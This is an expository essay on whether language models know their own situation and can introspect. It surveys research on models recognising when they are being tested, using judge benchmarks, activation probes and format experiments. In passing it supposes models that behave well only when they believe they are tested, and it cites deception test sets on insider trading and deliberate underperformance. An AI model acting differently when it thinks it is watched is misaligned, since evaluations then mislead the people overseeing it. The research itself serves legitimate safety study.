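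The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells another of Perry's cases, in which a bear attacks one of two hikers. Both hikers believe that the bear is attacking John. They share this picture of the world but occupy different places in it, so John curls up into a ball while David runs for help.

The philosopher David Lewis made this difference precise. An ordinary belief picks out the set of possible worlds in which it is true. On his account, a self-locating belief picks out a set of triples (w, t, i), where w is a world, t a time and i an individual. "Someone is testing a language model" is true or false of a whole world. "Someone is testing me" is true at (w, t, i) only if, in w, someone is testing i at t.

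The third item in the triple is unusual for a language model, because one network can serve many conversations at once. Suppose Anthropic tests Opus while customers are also using it. "Someone is testing Opus" is then true in every conversation, but "someone is testing me in this conversation" is true only in some. Opus could know its own name and everything about Anthropic's testing and still not know which kind of conversation it was in. It would have to find that out from the prompt, so reading the prompt can't by itself count against self-knowledge of this kind.

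### Whether "me" adds anything

A model may also be able to recognise a test from another model's transcript. *EvalDetectBench* relies on this ability in its method, in which a model reads a finished transcript and judges whether it comes from a test. In one experiment, each of six models judged transcripts of real use from all six, with about 50 transcripts per pairing. On average, the judges wrongly labelled transcripts as tests at a rate of 0.498 when the transcripts came from their own family of models and 0.521 when they did not. The rate depended more on which model had written the transcript, and all the judges found Claude Opus 4.5's the most like real use.

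These judges treated related models almost the same as unrelated ones, so they could have reached their verdicts without the concept "me". The objection is that Opus did the same, and wrote "I" only because assistants write that way.

The experiment shows that a model can recognise tests without locating itself, but not that this is all a model does during a test. Asking a model about a finished transcript puts it in the position of Perry watching the mirror. Even if the transcript is its own, the correct verdict is about "that model" and doesn't show what the model would conclude if it were taking the test.

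Some philosophers doubt that "I" is special. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever point out that someone looking for Clark Kent will also change what they do on learning that Clark Kent is Superman. Perry's discovery could then be the ordinary one that two descriptions fit the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that believing something of oneself as oneself would still be a distinctive kind of belief. The argument about Opus doesn't require settling this, because it needs only a link between "the system under test" and "the system whose reply this is". That link need not involve the word "I". Ruth Millikan imagined creatures who each have a private name for themselves, which they use only when thinking of themselves as themselves. A model can also write "I" without having made the link.

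Defenders of the self-knowledge view can also point out that people learn about their situation by inference, as models do. Perry inferred from a trail of sugar on the floor, not from any inner sense, that he was the one spilling it. Any other shopper could have followed the trail, but his conclusion was still about himself. It differed from another shopper's conclusion in its effect on what he did next. For a model, then, the question is whether concluding that it is being tested guides how it acts.

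Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, built a number-guessing game that tests a simple form of knowledge of one's own situation. Chat software labels each message with its source, such as the user or the model. In the game, the model receives a conversation containing a message whose writer claims to be the setter. The model should reply "Go ahead" if the message is labelled as its own, and guess a number if it is labelled as the user's. The wording is the same in both versions, and nobody asks the model who wrote it. An onlooker could also work out who the setter is, but would not have to reply as one of the players.

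Li and colleagues ran the game on six models, one of them in two modes. Under at least one of two versions of the rules, five of these seven set-ups made different moves depending on the label and passed a control-question check. The researchers then altered the part of the activations that marked a message as the model's own. In every set-up and version that had passed, at least one such change shifted the model's role in the game as predicted, and none shifted it the other way.

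A chatbot acts only through the assistant's lines and any tools it operates through them, so a representation that determines what the assistant does next also determines what the model does. A sceptic could compare the model to a novelist, who gives each character the right line without being any of them, but a novelist also has a life outside the dialogue. Functionally, this is enough for the first-person step to matter, though the step is very small. The game is about who wrote a message, not about tests, and the model can read the answer off a label. That label can also be false, as it is when the text is a prefill.

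The pizza case doesn't show that recognising a test changes a model's conduct, because Opus only added a comment. But the right answer to the question about toppings is the same whether or not the model is being tested, so even a model that knew its own situation perfectly would have had no reason to answer differently. Evidence would have to come from situations where being tested could affect what the model does, for instance where it behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, or badly because it has concluded that a simulated action can't hurt anyone.

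Even a change in conduct wouldn't be enough to show that a model knows its own situation. Training could give it a reflex to answer cautiously whenever a prompt looks like an exam, without the model concluding that it is the one being tested. Perry's conclusion that he was the shopper spilling sugar was more flexible, because it could combine with whatever else he knew or wanted. He might have apologised to the staff or swapped the torn sack for an intact one.

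An experimenter could look for the same flexibility by attaching an arbitrary consequence to the model's conclusion. For example, the experimenter could tell the model to answer in German if someone is testing it, and in English if the only test in the prompt is of somebody else. Some prompts would be needle tests of the model itself, and others would contain transcripts of needle tests that another model took. A model that could detect tests but not tell who was being tested would answer in German to both. The experiment would show what the model can do when an instruction raises the subject of testing, but not whether it would think of the subject unprompted, as Opus did.

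### No access to internal states

None of this requires a model to observe its own processing. Philosophers distinguish two ways of being wrong about oneself. In a tangle of bodies, a person may see a broken arm and say "I have a broken arm" when the arm is somebody else's. But if she feels pain and says "I am in pain", she can't have mistaken someone else's pain for her own in that way.

"Someone is testing me" is like the claim about the arm. If a user had planted the pizza sentence to catch a colleague who was supposed to read the documents, Opus would have been right that it was a test but wrong about who was being tested. It could make that mistake because it was relying on outside evidence, as Perry was when he followed the sugar.

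A model could meet all three of Berglund and colleagues' conditions by combining what it learned about language models in training with information in its prompts, and still be unable to report anything about its own activations. Another model could accurately flag which of its answers were guesses without knowing that it was a language model.

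## Three standards for genuine self-monitoring

Suppose a model adds "I was guessing" to an answer that was indeed a guess. The model may have reread its own vague wording, as any user could. An internal sign of uncertainty may have produced the warning directly. Or training may have taught the model to add those words to every answer about medieval history. Nobody in the debate would call the trained habit introspection. Researchers disagree about whether rereading counts as self-monitoring, and about what kind of internal sign a report must be based on to count.

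Three standards cover the range of answers. The thin standard requires only that a model's report of its internal state be accurate and that the state help cause the report. The functional standard adds conditions on how the state leads to the report. The strict standard requires privileged access, meaning information that outsiders lack, and a representation of the model's own processing. Researchers define privileged access in several ways, and the choice of definition matters most for the strict standard.

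### A causal link between state and report

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a deliberately minimal standard. A model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The standard does not require the model's access to be immediate or unavailable to anyone else, though both are traditional hallmarks of introspection.

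Comșa and Shanahan illustrate the definition with one example that fails it and one that meets it. For the first, they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They allow that parts of the account might loosely match something in the network. For example, the rhymes in the opening lines did help cause the later ones. But they think Gemini was most likely imitating what human writers say about writing, in which case the states it described did not cause the description.

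The successful case concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token. If the network gives token i the score zᵢ, then at temperature T

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

Text generated at a higher temperature contains more unlikely words. If two candidate tokens score 2 and 0, for example, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and 79% at 1.5. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described this as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered "HIGH".

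Comșa and Shanahan count the answer as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the answer. The model did worse when asked to estimate its temperature without the sentence to reason from, and usually denied having one.

### What counts as privileged access

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this standard is too broad. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can now say correctly whether she has a fever, and her body temperature caused her answer by way of the thermometer. This meets the thin definition, but she has only read an instrument that anyone else could have read.

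They would add a requirement of privileged access, meaning an advantage over outsiders. They define a process as introspective if it yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with a copy of the network and enough computing power could rerun it and recover every activation, so without the limit no model could have an advantage. They require the advantage for a practical reason, which is that a model's own report adds nothing if an outsider can judge its state just as well with the same effort.

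To test the temperature example, Song and colleagues asked four models from the GPT and Gemini families for "factual", "crazy" or unspecified sentences, at temperatures from 0 to 2. All four nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did from the same sentences, and none of the judgements were more accurate than chance.

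This is weaker evidence against the thin definition than it looks. The thin definition already requires accuracy, so reports at chance level fail it even without the added requirement. Temperature was also an unlikely place to find privileged access, because it acts on the network's scores after the network has computed them, so the model can detect it only through the words that come out. The thermometer argument is the better objection because it applies even when the report is accurate.

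Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, draw the line between insider and outsider differently. They give the example of hunger, which a person knows she feels without watching herself, while others have to infer it from her face or from what she says. By their definition, a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can access the quantity because its internal states encode it, and an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover it. A trained linear probe can read a property off the activations with very little computation, so it might beat the model's own report under Song and colleagues' definition. The probe doesn't count under Aoki and colleagues' definition, because their observer sees only text.

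Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, define introspection by what a model can work out about its own behaviour. They write π(a|s) for the model's policy, the probability that it continues text s with a. For any function f, the model is f-introspective if it can directly and accurately compute f(π(a|s), s). If f picks out the second word of a reply, for example, the model must be able to name that word when asked, without first writing the reply or any reasoning. This definition covers only what the model will do, and they use the term "mechanistic introspection" for the computation of facts about its internal workings. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes privileged access as a common prerequisite for introspection and reports that researchers still debate whether language models have it.

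### Lindsey's four criteria

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets a functional standard with four criteria in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He designed the criteria for experiments in which he injected concepts into a model's activations.

*Accuracy* means that the model describes its internal state correctly. A model that claims knowledge it lacks fails here.

*Grounding* means that the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description. A model's description of itself as "a transformer-based language model" may be accurate without being grounded, because the model could be repeating a phrase it learned in training.

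*Internality* means that the state's influence on the description doesn't pass through text the model has already produced. A model may notice from the strangeness of its own earlier replies that someone has bypassed its safety training. Lindsey considers that useful, but not introspective. The temperature report also fails this standard, because Gemini judged its setting from a sentence it had just written.

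*Metacognitive representation* means that the model registers a fact about its own state before or while reporting it. In Lindsey's example, researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while they stimulate neurons that push it to say "love". The model starts with "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The sentence is true, and the stimulation caused it, but the model need not have recognised anything about itself until the sentence was complete.

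Lindsey tries to avoid this problem by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. Injecting a concept such as "love" does not by itself push the model towards answering "yes". He argues that if the model answers "yes" with the concept injected and "no" without it, it must have internally recognised something about its state, if only that it was unusual. He calls this indirect evidence and says that he has not directly demonstrated a metacognitive representation.

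### Why private information may not be enough

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets the strictest of the three standards. It requires privileged access, meaning that a report depends on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. It also requires second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from representations of the model's other representations. For "I was guessing" to qualify, the model would need an internal state that represents the process behind its answer as a guess.

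On one view, privileged access is necessary for genuine self-monitoring but not sufficient, because every computation in a language model runs on hidden states. When a model labels a film review as negative, it computes the label from those states, and nobody concludes that it introspects on its representation of sentiment. If the label instead described an internal quantity that no reader could infer from the text, a model that gave it correctly would be using private information, but it might be doing the same kind of computation as it did with the review.

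Singh and colleagues compare what is missing to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses values in memory, for instance by multiplying a price by a quantity. A reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. It might detect that "price" holds text instead of a number, and stop before multiplying. Language models always use their hidden states, but that doesn't settle whether they also represent those states the way a reflective program represents its values.

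Accurate reports can't answer that question, as Singh and colleagues show with a very simple rule. The rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a hidden state exceeds a threshold. The norm is the length of the vector, ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + …). If a researcher adds a concept vector v of length 1 with strength α, then

‖h + αv‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h·v) + α²

Suppose ‖h‖ and α are both 10, and v is at right angles to h, so h·v = 0. The injection raises the norm from 10 to about 14, so a rule with a threshold of 12 prints its sentence. The sentence is true, the injection caused it, and nobody could have inferred it from the prompt, but the rule would work the same way if it printed "hello" instead.

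This rule meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition. It also meets Song and colleagues' definition, unless that definition is amended, as they suggest, to exclude very low-level states such as the value of a single neuron. The rule meets Lindsey's criteria of accuracy, grounding and internality. His fourth criterion is harder to apply, because something inside the system registers the high norm before the sentence appears. The rule also gives the right answers to his question about unexpected thoughts, so correct answers to that question don't show whether a model represents its own state.

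An experimenter can show where the rule fails by varying the norm independently of the intervention. If h·v is −5 in the example above, the norm stays at exactly 10, so the rule prints nothing even though the researcher has altered the activations. A strange prompt might also push the norm above 12 without any intervention. Singh and colleagues list such tests as one kind of evidence for a real monitor. They would also expect a representation of "my processing is abnormal" to respond to several kinds of abnormality. And they would expect other processes in the model to use that representation, for example to hedge or correct an answer, which would connect monitoring to control.

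Even so, any monitor might look like a simple mechanism when examined closely. Singh and colleagues reply with an idea from the philosopher William Ramsey. A strip made of two metals bends as the temperature changes, but calling the strip a representation of temperature explains nothing extra unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. Singh and colleagues also admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, so passing all their experiments would not be enough to meet their standard. For now, the second condition is more useful as a warning against reading too much into a success than as a test.

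### Precedents in people and monkeys

Psychologists had similar disputes about people. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often confabulate, sincerely inventing explanations for their own behaviour. A shopper who took the nearest of several identical scarves, for example, might say that its fabric felt softer. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, read Nisbett and Wilson as saying that people do detect that something unusual has happened in their processing, but then confabulate about what it was. If so, a person's report that "something felt off" may be reliable and rest on private information even when the explanation that follows is invented.

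Monkeys can't give explanations, so experimenters rely on their choices. In Hampton (2001), *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, a monkey saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick the same picture from a set. On some trials it could decline the test and take a less preferred food. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, the monkeys' memory got worse with longer delays and they declined tests at long delays, but their accuracy stayed high even at those delays when they could decline the test.

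Some invented numbers show why accuracy matters. Suppose that after a long delay a monkey remembers the picture half the time, and that it is right 90% of the time when it remembers and 25% when it doesn't. If it has to take every test, it scores ½ × 90% + ½ × 25% = 57.5%. If it declines half the tests at random, it scores the same on the rest. If it declines exactly the tests for which it has forgotten the picture, it scores 90%. Higher accuracy on the tests it chooses than on tests it has to take therefore suggests that its choice depends on something related to its memory.

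A monkey that declines a memory test need not be responding to an internal cue. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* describes an alternative in which the monkey declines whenever a picture looks complicated or hard to remember. Anyone in the room could then see the cue, just as anyone who read the documents could see the clash of topics in the pizza case. Templer and Hampton (2011) reported robust evidence of memory awareness across several tests of generalisation. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, six monkeys judged their memory accurately during the delay as well as at the test. The test's appearance can't explain a judgement made before the test begins, although the original picture's appearance still might.

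The philosopher Peter Carruthers raised a different objection, which applies even if the cue is private. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that he and David Williams explain such choices as first-order appraisals of risk, or as effects of curiosity or anxiety. On this reading, a weak memory makes the test seem risky or makes the monkey anxious, so it takes the other food without representing that it has forgotten. The developmental psychologist Josef Perner also distinguishes being in a state from knowing that one is in it. Hampton (2019) still holds that some of the monkeys' metacognition appears to rest on introspection of private mental states.

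Carruthers's monkey resembles the threshold rule because in both cases an internal state produces suitable behaviour without anything representing that state. Singh and colleagues note that progress in the animal debate eventually required evidence from the brain as well as from behaviour. Researchers have an advantage with language models, because those with access to the network can observe every internal computation.

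### What an inferential theory of self-knowledge allows

Carruthers is strict about what counts as metacognition, but in his inferential theory of self-knowledge, people learn what they think by the same kind of interpretation they apply to others, not by looking directly at their own thoughts. A student may realise that she doesn't know a topic because she hears herself giving slow, muddled answers, which her teacher can hear too. Comșa and Shanahan favour a view of this kind for language models, but take no position on people.

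If the inferential theory is right, the strict standard is too demanding. Anyone who applied it consistently would have to deny that the student has introspected, and perhaps that people introspect at all. Singh and colleagues accept that models could satisfy an inferential standard more easily. They challenge the stronger claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own hidden states, beyond ordinary computation. An inferential theorist could accept all their experimental results and still say that a model introspects.

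The theory also shows that a system can meet either of the two strict conditions without meeting the other. Gemini's answer about its temperature was an explicit conclusion about itself, but it was drawn from evidence that anyone could use. The threshold rule uses private evidence but draws no conclusion about anything, so an inferential theorist can drop the requirement of privileged access and still reject the rule.

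A plausible self-description still counts only if it rests on a good inference. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the models took a crazy sentence as a sign of a high temperature even though they had been told to write one. A careful outside observer would have taken that instruction into account. A warning such as "I was guessing" is also less useful if the model reaches it by rereading its answer, because another reader could give the same warning. For most users, though, the model is the only reader available.

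### Scoring the pizza remark

Taken literally, Opus's remark fails all three standards because it is about the documents and someone else's possible intentions, not about Opus's own internal state.

A more generous reader could take the remark to imply "I noticed a mismatch", a claim about Opus's processing. The table scores that claim on the three standards' criteria and on Song and colleagues' added requirement.

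| Criterion | Verdict on "I noticed a mismatch" | What a transcript can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate report with a causal link (Comșa and Shanahan) | Plausible but untested | The link, only where it runs through visible text |
| Accuracy (Lindsey) | Probably met, since Opus described the mismatch correctly | Can make it likely |
| Grounding (Lindsey) | Plausible but untested | Nothing |
| Internality (Lindsey) | Uncertain, since Opus had just quoted the sentence | Can reveal a possible route through earlier output |
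| Metacognitive representation (Lindsey) | No evidence | Nothing |
| Advantage over a third party (Song and colleagues) | No sign of one | Nothing without a comparison with other observers |
| Privileged access (Singh and colleagues) | Not shown, since the cue is in the text | Can reveal a public cue |
| Second-order computation (Singh and colleagues) | No evidence | Nothing |

Privileged access is the easiest of the strict criteria to judge here. Because the cue was in the text, the remark alone can't show that Opus used private information. It also doesn't show that Opus lacked such information, since a system with excellent access to its own processing could comment on an odd sentence too.

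Animal behaviour researchers would probably reach the same verdict. *Chimpanzees show subtle signs of uncertainty when choices are more difficult* distinguishes procedural metacognition, which uses simple rules such as "if it cannot be remembered easily, then seek more information", from declarative metacognition, in which the animal explicitly represents those rules. Researchers generally look for private, internally generated cues before they credit an animal with either kind. The pizza remark would therefore not count as metacognition even if second-order representation were not required.

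A transcript is more useful for identifying weak evidence than for establishing self-monitoring. It can show that a model said nothing about its own state, or that the answer was available in the prompt. Experiments are needed to establish both grounding and an advantage over outsiders. The thin standard comes closest to being testable from a transcript alone, but even then Comșa and Shanahan needed to know the real temperature setting to tell whether Gemini was right.

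A remark such as "I nearly missed this sentence" would have given researchers more to test, because it makes a claim about Opus's own retrieval that the documents don't contain. Anthropic could have repeated the test with small changes to the haystack and counted how often Opus failed to find the needle. It could also have asked other models to predict, from the same prompt, which needles Opus would nearly miss. If Opus had identified those needles more reliably than the other models using the same amount of computation, its remarks would have met Song and colleagues' requirement, though Singh and colleagues would still have asked what produced them.

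## Do models recognise tests by their situation or by surface features?

A model that correctly calls a conversation a test may have worked out what the conversation is for, or it may only have noticed that the question came with four lettered options. Most measures of evaluation awareness score both cases the same. Surface features such as layout, wording and length often accompany tests, but they don't make a conversation a test. A model that relies on them will mistake a real request that looks like an exam for a test, and it will miss a test that looks like ordinary work.

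### Asking a model whether a transcript is a test

In the usual method, one model acts as a judge. It reads a finished transcript and answers several questions about whether the transcript comes from a test or from real use. Researchers call these probe questions, though they have nothing to do with linear probes. Each answer counts as a vote v, which is 1 for a test and 0 for real use. With K questions about a transcript τ,

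P(eval)(τ) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

P(eval) is the share of questions on which the judge votes "test", so a transcript that gets three such votes out of four scores 0.75. The judge does not estimate a probability. Researchers then compute an AUROC from these scores.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) was the first systematic study of this kind. Li and colleagues, who built *EvalDetectBench* as a successor, report that the earlier study tested nine of the most capable models of the time on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The AUROC reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.

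*EvalDetectBench* keeps the method but replaces much of the material. It has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and the real ones include coding sessions that developers had published and chats that people had shared. It also selects questions separately for each judge. Needham and colleagues had picked five questions that suited GPT-4.1 and used them for every judge. Li and colleagues started with 20 questions, three of which avoid the subject of testing and ask, for instance, whether the conversation seems to have arisen spontaneously. For each judge, they tried every combination of up to five questions (21,699 in all) on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the one with the highest AUROC. A search that large can find combinations that score well by chance, but when they checked four models on transcripts left out of the search, the chosen questions did about as well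 as the fixed five for one model and better for the other three.

Of the 12 judges, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, 0.89, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, 0.76. The newest judge from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models, and the four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, because asking whether a transcript is a test brings up the idea of a test. If the question makes every transcript seem more test-like by the same amount, the ranking of the transcripts stays the same, and so does the AUROC. Both change if the question affects doubtful cases more.

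The averaging also hides conflicts between a single judge's answers. GPT-5.4 judged transcripts from SWE-bench (software repairs) and GDPval (office tasks). It almost never classified the motive as measuring performance (0.00 to 0.05), but it nearly always classified the same transcripts as coming from a benchmark (above 0.89). Both answers are defensible because the work is realistic but still scored.

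One GDPval task asked for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and mentioned that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive and correctly called the transcript artificial. GPT-5.4 thought hardest about the task's purpose but wrongly called the transcript practical, reasoning that real work gets reviewed too. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show whether a judge considered a task's purpose or relied on a telltale phrase.

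### The effect of who wrote the transcript

Li and colleagues found that P(eval) also depends on which model wrote the assistant's side of a transcript, even though this is irrelevant to whether the transcript is a test. In the experiment where six models judged one another's transcripts, every transcript came from real use, so an unbiased measure would not vary with the writer. The researchers divided the variance in P(eval) among the possible sources.

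| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Which model wrote the transcript | 11.25% |
| Which model judged it | 27.08% |
| The particular pairing of writer and judge | 3.21% |
| Everything else | 58.47% |

Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts, which every judge rated the most like real use, received an average P(eval) of 0.410. Transcripts by GPT models averaged 0.527 and those by Gemini models 0.603. Judges would therefore look more accurate if the pool of real conversations contained many Claude transcripts than if it contained few. When Li and colleagues adjusted the scores for the type of conversation and the model family that wrote each transcript, AUROCs rose by 0.03 to 0.07, as much as some of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking.

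The difference between models' conversations could have come from the models' writing or from their users, since people may ask Claude for different things. To separate the two, the researchers cut each conversation down to the user's first message and the reply. With the original replies, average P(eval) ranged from 0.569 for Opus 4.5's conversations to 0.717 for GPT-5.4's. When each judge wrote its own replies to the same messages, the averages ranged from 0.390 to 0.488, and the messages from Opus 4.5's users had the highest average. Opus 4.5's conversations had therefore looked least like tests because of how it replied, even though its users' messages looked slightly more like tests than the others.

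These results bear on whether recognising a test involves self-knowledge. If judges recognised their own writing and treated it specially, each would rate its own transcripts differently from how other judges did. That effect would be part of the variance explained by the pairing of writer and judge, which is only 3.21% of the total and includes any other effects specific to particular pairs. The nearly equal averages for a judge's own family and for others (0.498 and 0.521) also suggest little special treatment. Judges did find conversations less like tests when they had written the reply themselves, but a fresh reply probably differs from one in a logged coding session in several other ways.

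These benchmarks mostly measure a skill that any good reader could apply to anyone's transcript, and it depends partly on the text's style. But a model might also use what it knows about itself during a test.

### The reasons that models give

Needham and colleagues sorted models' reasons for calling something a test into four types. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* describes these as task formatting (such as multiple-choice options), synthetic inputs (such as made-up names and websites), memorisation of a known benchmark, and meta-reasoning, where the model infers from context that someone is testing a particular ability.

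The paper applies this scheme to six small open models from Google, Microsoft and Meta, with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Each model classified 200 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), 100 school maths problems from a benchmark and 100 messages from real users, and explained its answers. A larger model sorted the explanations and agreed with human sorters 93% of the time. In models below 5 billion parameters, formatting and synthetic inputs made up over 90% of the reasons. In models near 12 billion parameters, their share fell to about 60%, while memorisation and meta-reasoning together rose to about 35%.

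This is some evidence of a shift from format towards context. But part of the 35% is memorisation, and a model can recall that a problem comes from a benchmark without considering who sent it or why. The trend also covers only models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones known for suspecting tests. And the reason a model states may not be what produced its answer.

Two further experiments in the paper depend less on stated reasons. In one, the researchers measured how much each token pushed two Microsoft models towards the answer "Evaluation" and away from "Deployment". They used integrated gradients, a method that starts from an input of zeros and moves to the real input in small steps, here 50. If xᵢ is the vector for token i and F is the model's preference for "Evaluation", then

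contribution of token i = xᵢ · (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ over the steps)

The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. The larger model was therefore drawing on more of the text. However, the researchers built the prompts for this experiment around formatting and synthetic inputs, so the experiment can't show how often either model uses other cues.

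The other experiment used prompts that the six models strongly associated with evaluation. Replacing the phrases that suggested a test changed 48% of the verdicts on average. Pushing the activations away from "evaluation" without editing the text changed 27%, and combining the two methods changed 71%. In Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, editing changed far more verdicts than pushing (46.5% against 17.5%), while in the version with 12 billion the two were about equal (40.5% and 39.0%). Wording clearly caused many of these verdicts. But rewriting a prompt can change its apparent purpose as well as its format, so the edits don't completely isolate the effect of format.

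### What linear probes pick up

Reading the activations directly avoids having to ask the model about tests. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, did this with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Their preferred probe came from pairs of texts that differ in a single letter. Both texts ask whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, with "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" as options, and the assistant answers A in one and B in the other. The researchers averaged the activations at the answer for each side, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1:

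v = (h̄_test − h̄_real) / ‖h̄_test − h̄_real‖

A new prompt's score is the average of h·v over its tokens. Nguyen and colleagues trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers, and kept the probe from the best layer for each training set. On SAD's excerpts from tests and real use, these six probes had AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829.

The preferred probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random vector, 0.584 for a classifier using only prompt length, and 0.598 for one counting special characters. Nguyen and colleagues go too far in concluding that the probe wasn't simply exploiting surface features, because these baselines cover only two such features, and they found that maths questions from real users also produced test-like activations. The AUROCs may also be a little high, because the researchers chose the layers using the same excerpts they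 reported scores on.

They also ran the probe on four sets of prompts that other researchers had designed to test models for deception. It classified 100% of the prompts about insider trading as test-like, 94.2% of those about deliberately underperforming, 80.6% of a role-playing set, and 37.0% of a set of short prompts close to everyday situations. Contrived stakes could explain this ordering, but so could prompt length. The everyday prompts were shorter, and the researchers noticed that prompts classified as tests tended to be longer and more structured.

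Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same kind of probe to 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. They report a power law, a relation of the form

|AUROC − 0.5| ≈ c · Nᵏ

where N is the number of parameters and c and k are constants. If this held, one could forecast how well future models would distinguish tests. It can't hold indefinitely, because the left side can never exceed 0.5. It also counts a probe that ranks every prompt backwards as a perfect one. The researchers left out the Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, because they suspected that these had seen benchmark data in training. The Qwen models also didn't follow the trend, so leaving them out made it look cleaner. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters stayed in and departed from the trend too.

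Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included the previously excluded model family. Across six sizes of Qwen 2.5, the best AUROC rose from 0.711 in the smallest model to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and ended at 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell with size, from 0.756 to 0.660 to 0.586. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters had the highest score, 0.873, but did no better than chance when asked directly.

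Manek also checked whether the models had memorised SAD. None of them could reproduce the rest of a question from its first 60%. SAD's questions were also slightly harder for them to predict than comparable ones, whereas memorised questions would have been easier. The models may still be generally familiar with how people write about AI tests, but direct contamination is unlikely to explain Qwen's irregular scores.

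In the larger Qwen models, the best probe was close to the start of the network, at a relative depth of 0.021 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.031 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly and have it available earlier. But the 14-billion model has 48 layers, and 0.021 is 1/48, so its best probe apparently reads the activations as they enter the first layer. There, each vector represents a single token, because no layer has yet mixed in information from the others, and averaging the scores amounts to a weighted count of words. If the probe does read from that point, a measure of which words a prompt contains, without what they mean together, reached an AUROC of 0.754, higher than any probe on the deeper layers of that model.

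### Crossing format with purpose

Varying a prompt's format and purpose independently is a direct way to separate the two explanations. Devbunova (2026) did this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, using Llama-3.1-8B and four kinds of prompts. She first trained a probe in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages, after matching the two sets for length. She then trained a second probe on all four kinds, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

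| Prompts | Format | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions and maths problems | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Conversational | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real users' messages | Conversational | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe's classifications followed the format almost perfectly, regardless of purpose. Tone didn't explain this, because the probe still classified real messages as real use nearly every time when they were rewritten in formal academic prose without the benchmark layout. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) also raised a probe's average realism score by 30% by rewriting 371 role-playing prompts to sound more like real use while trying to preserve their meaning.

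This result is strong evidence against probes trained on benchmarks and chats, but weaker evidence against the probe Nguyen and colleagues prefer. Both texts in each of its training pairs had the same format, so it couldn't have learned to detect format from differences within pairs. Format may still have helped it on SAD's excerpts.

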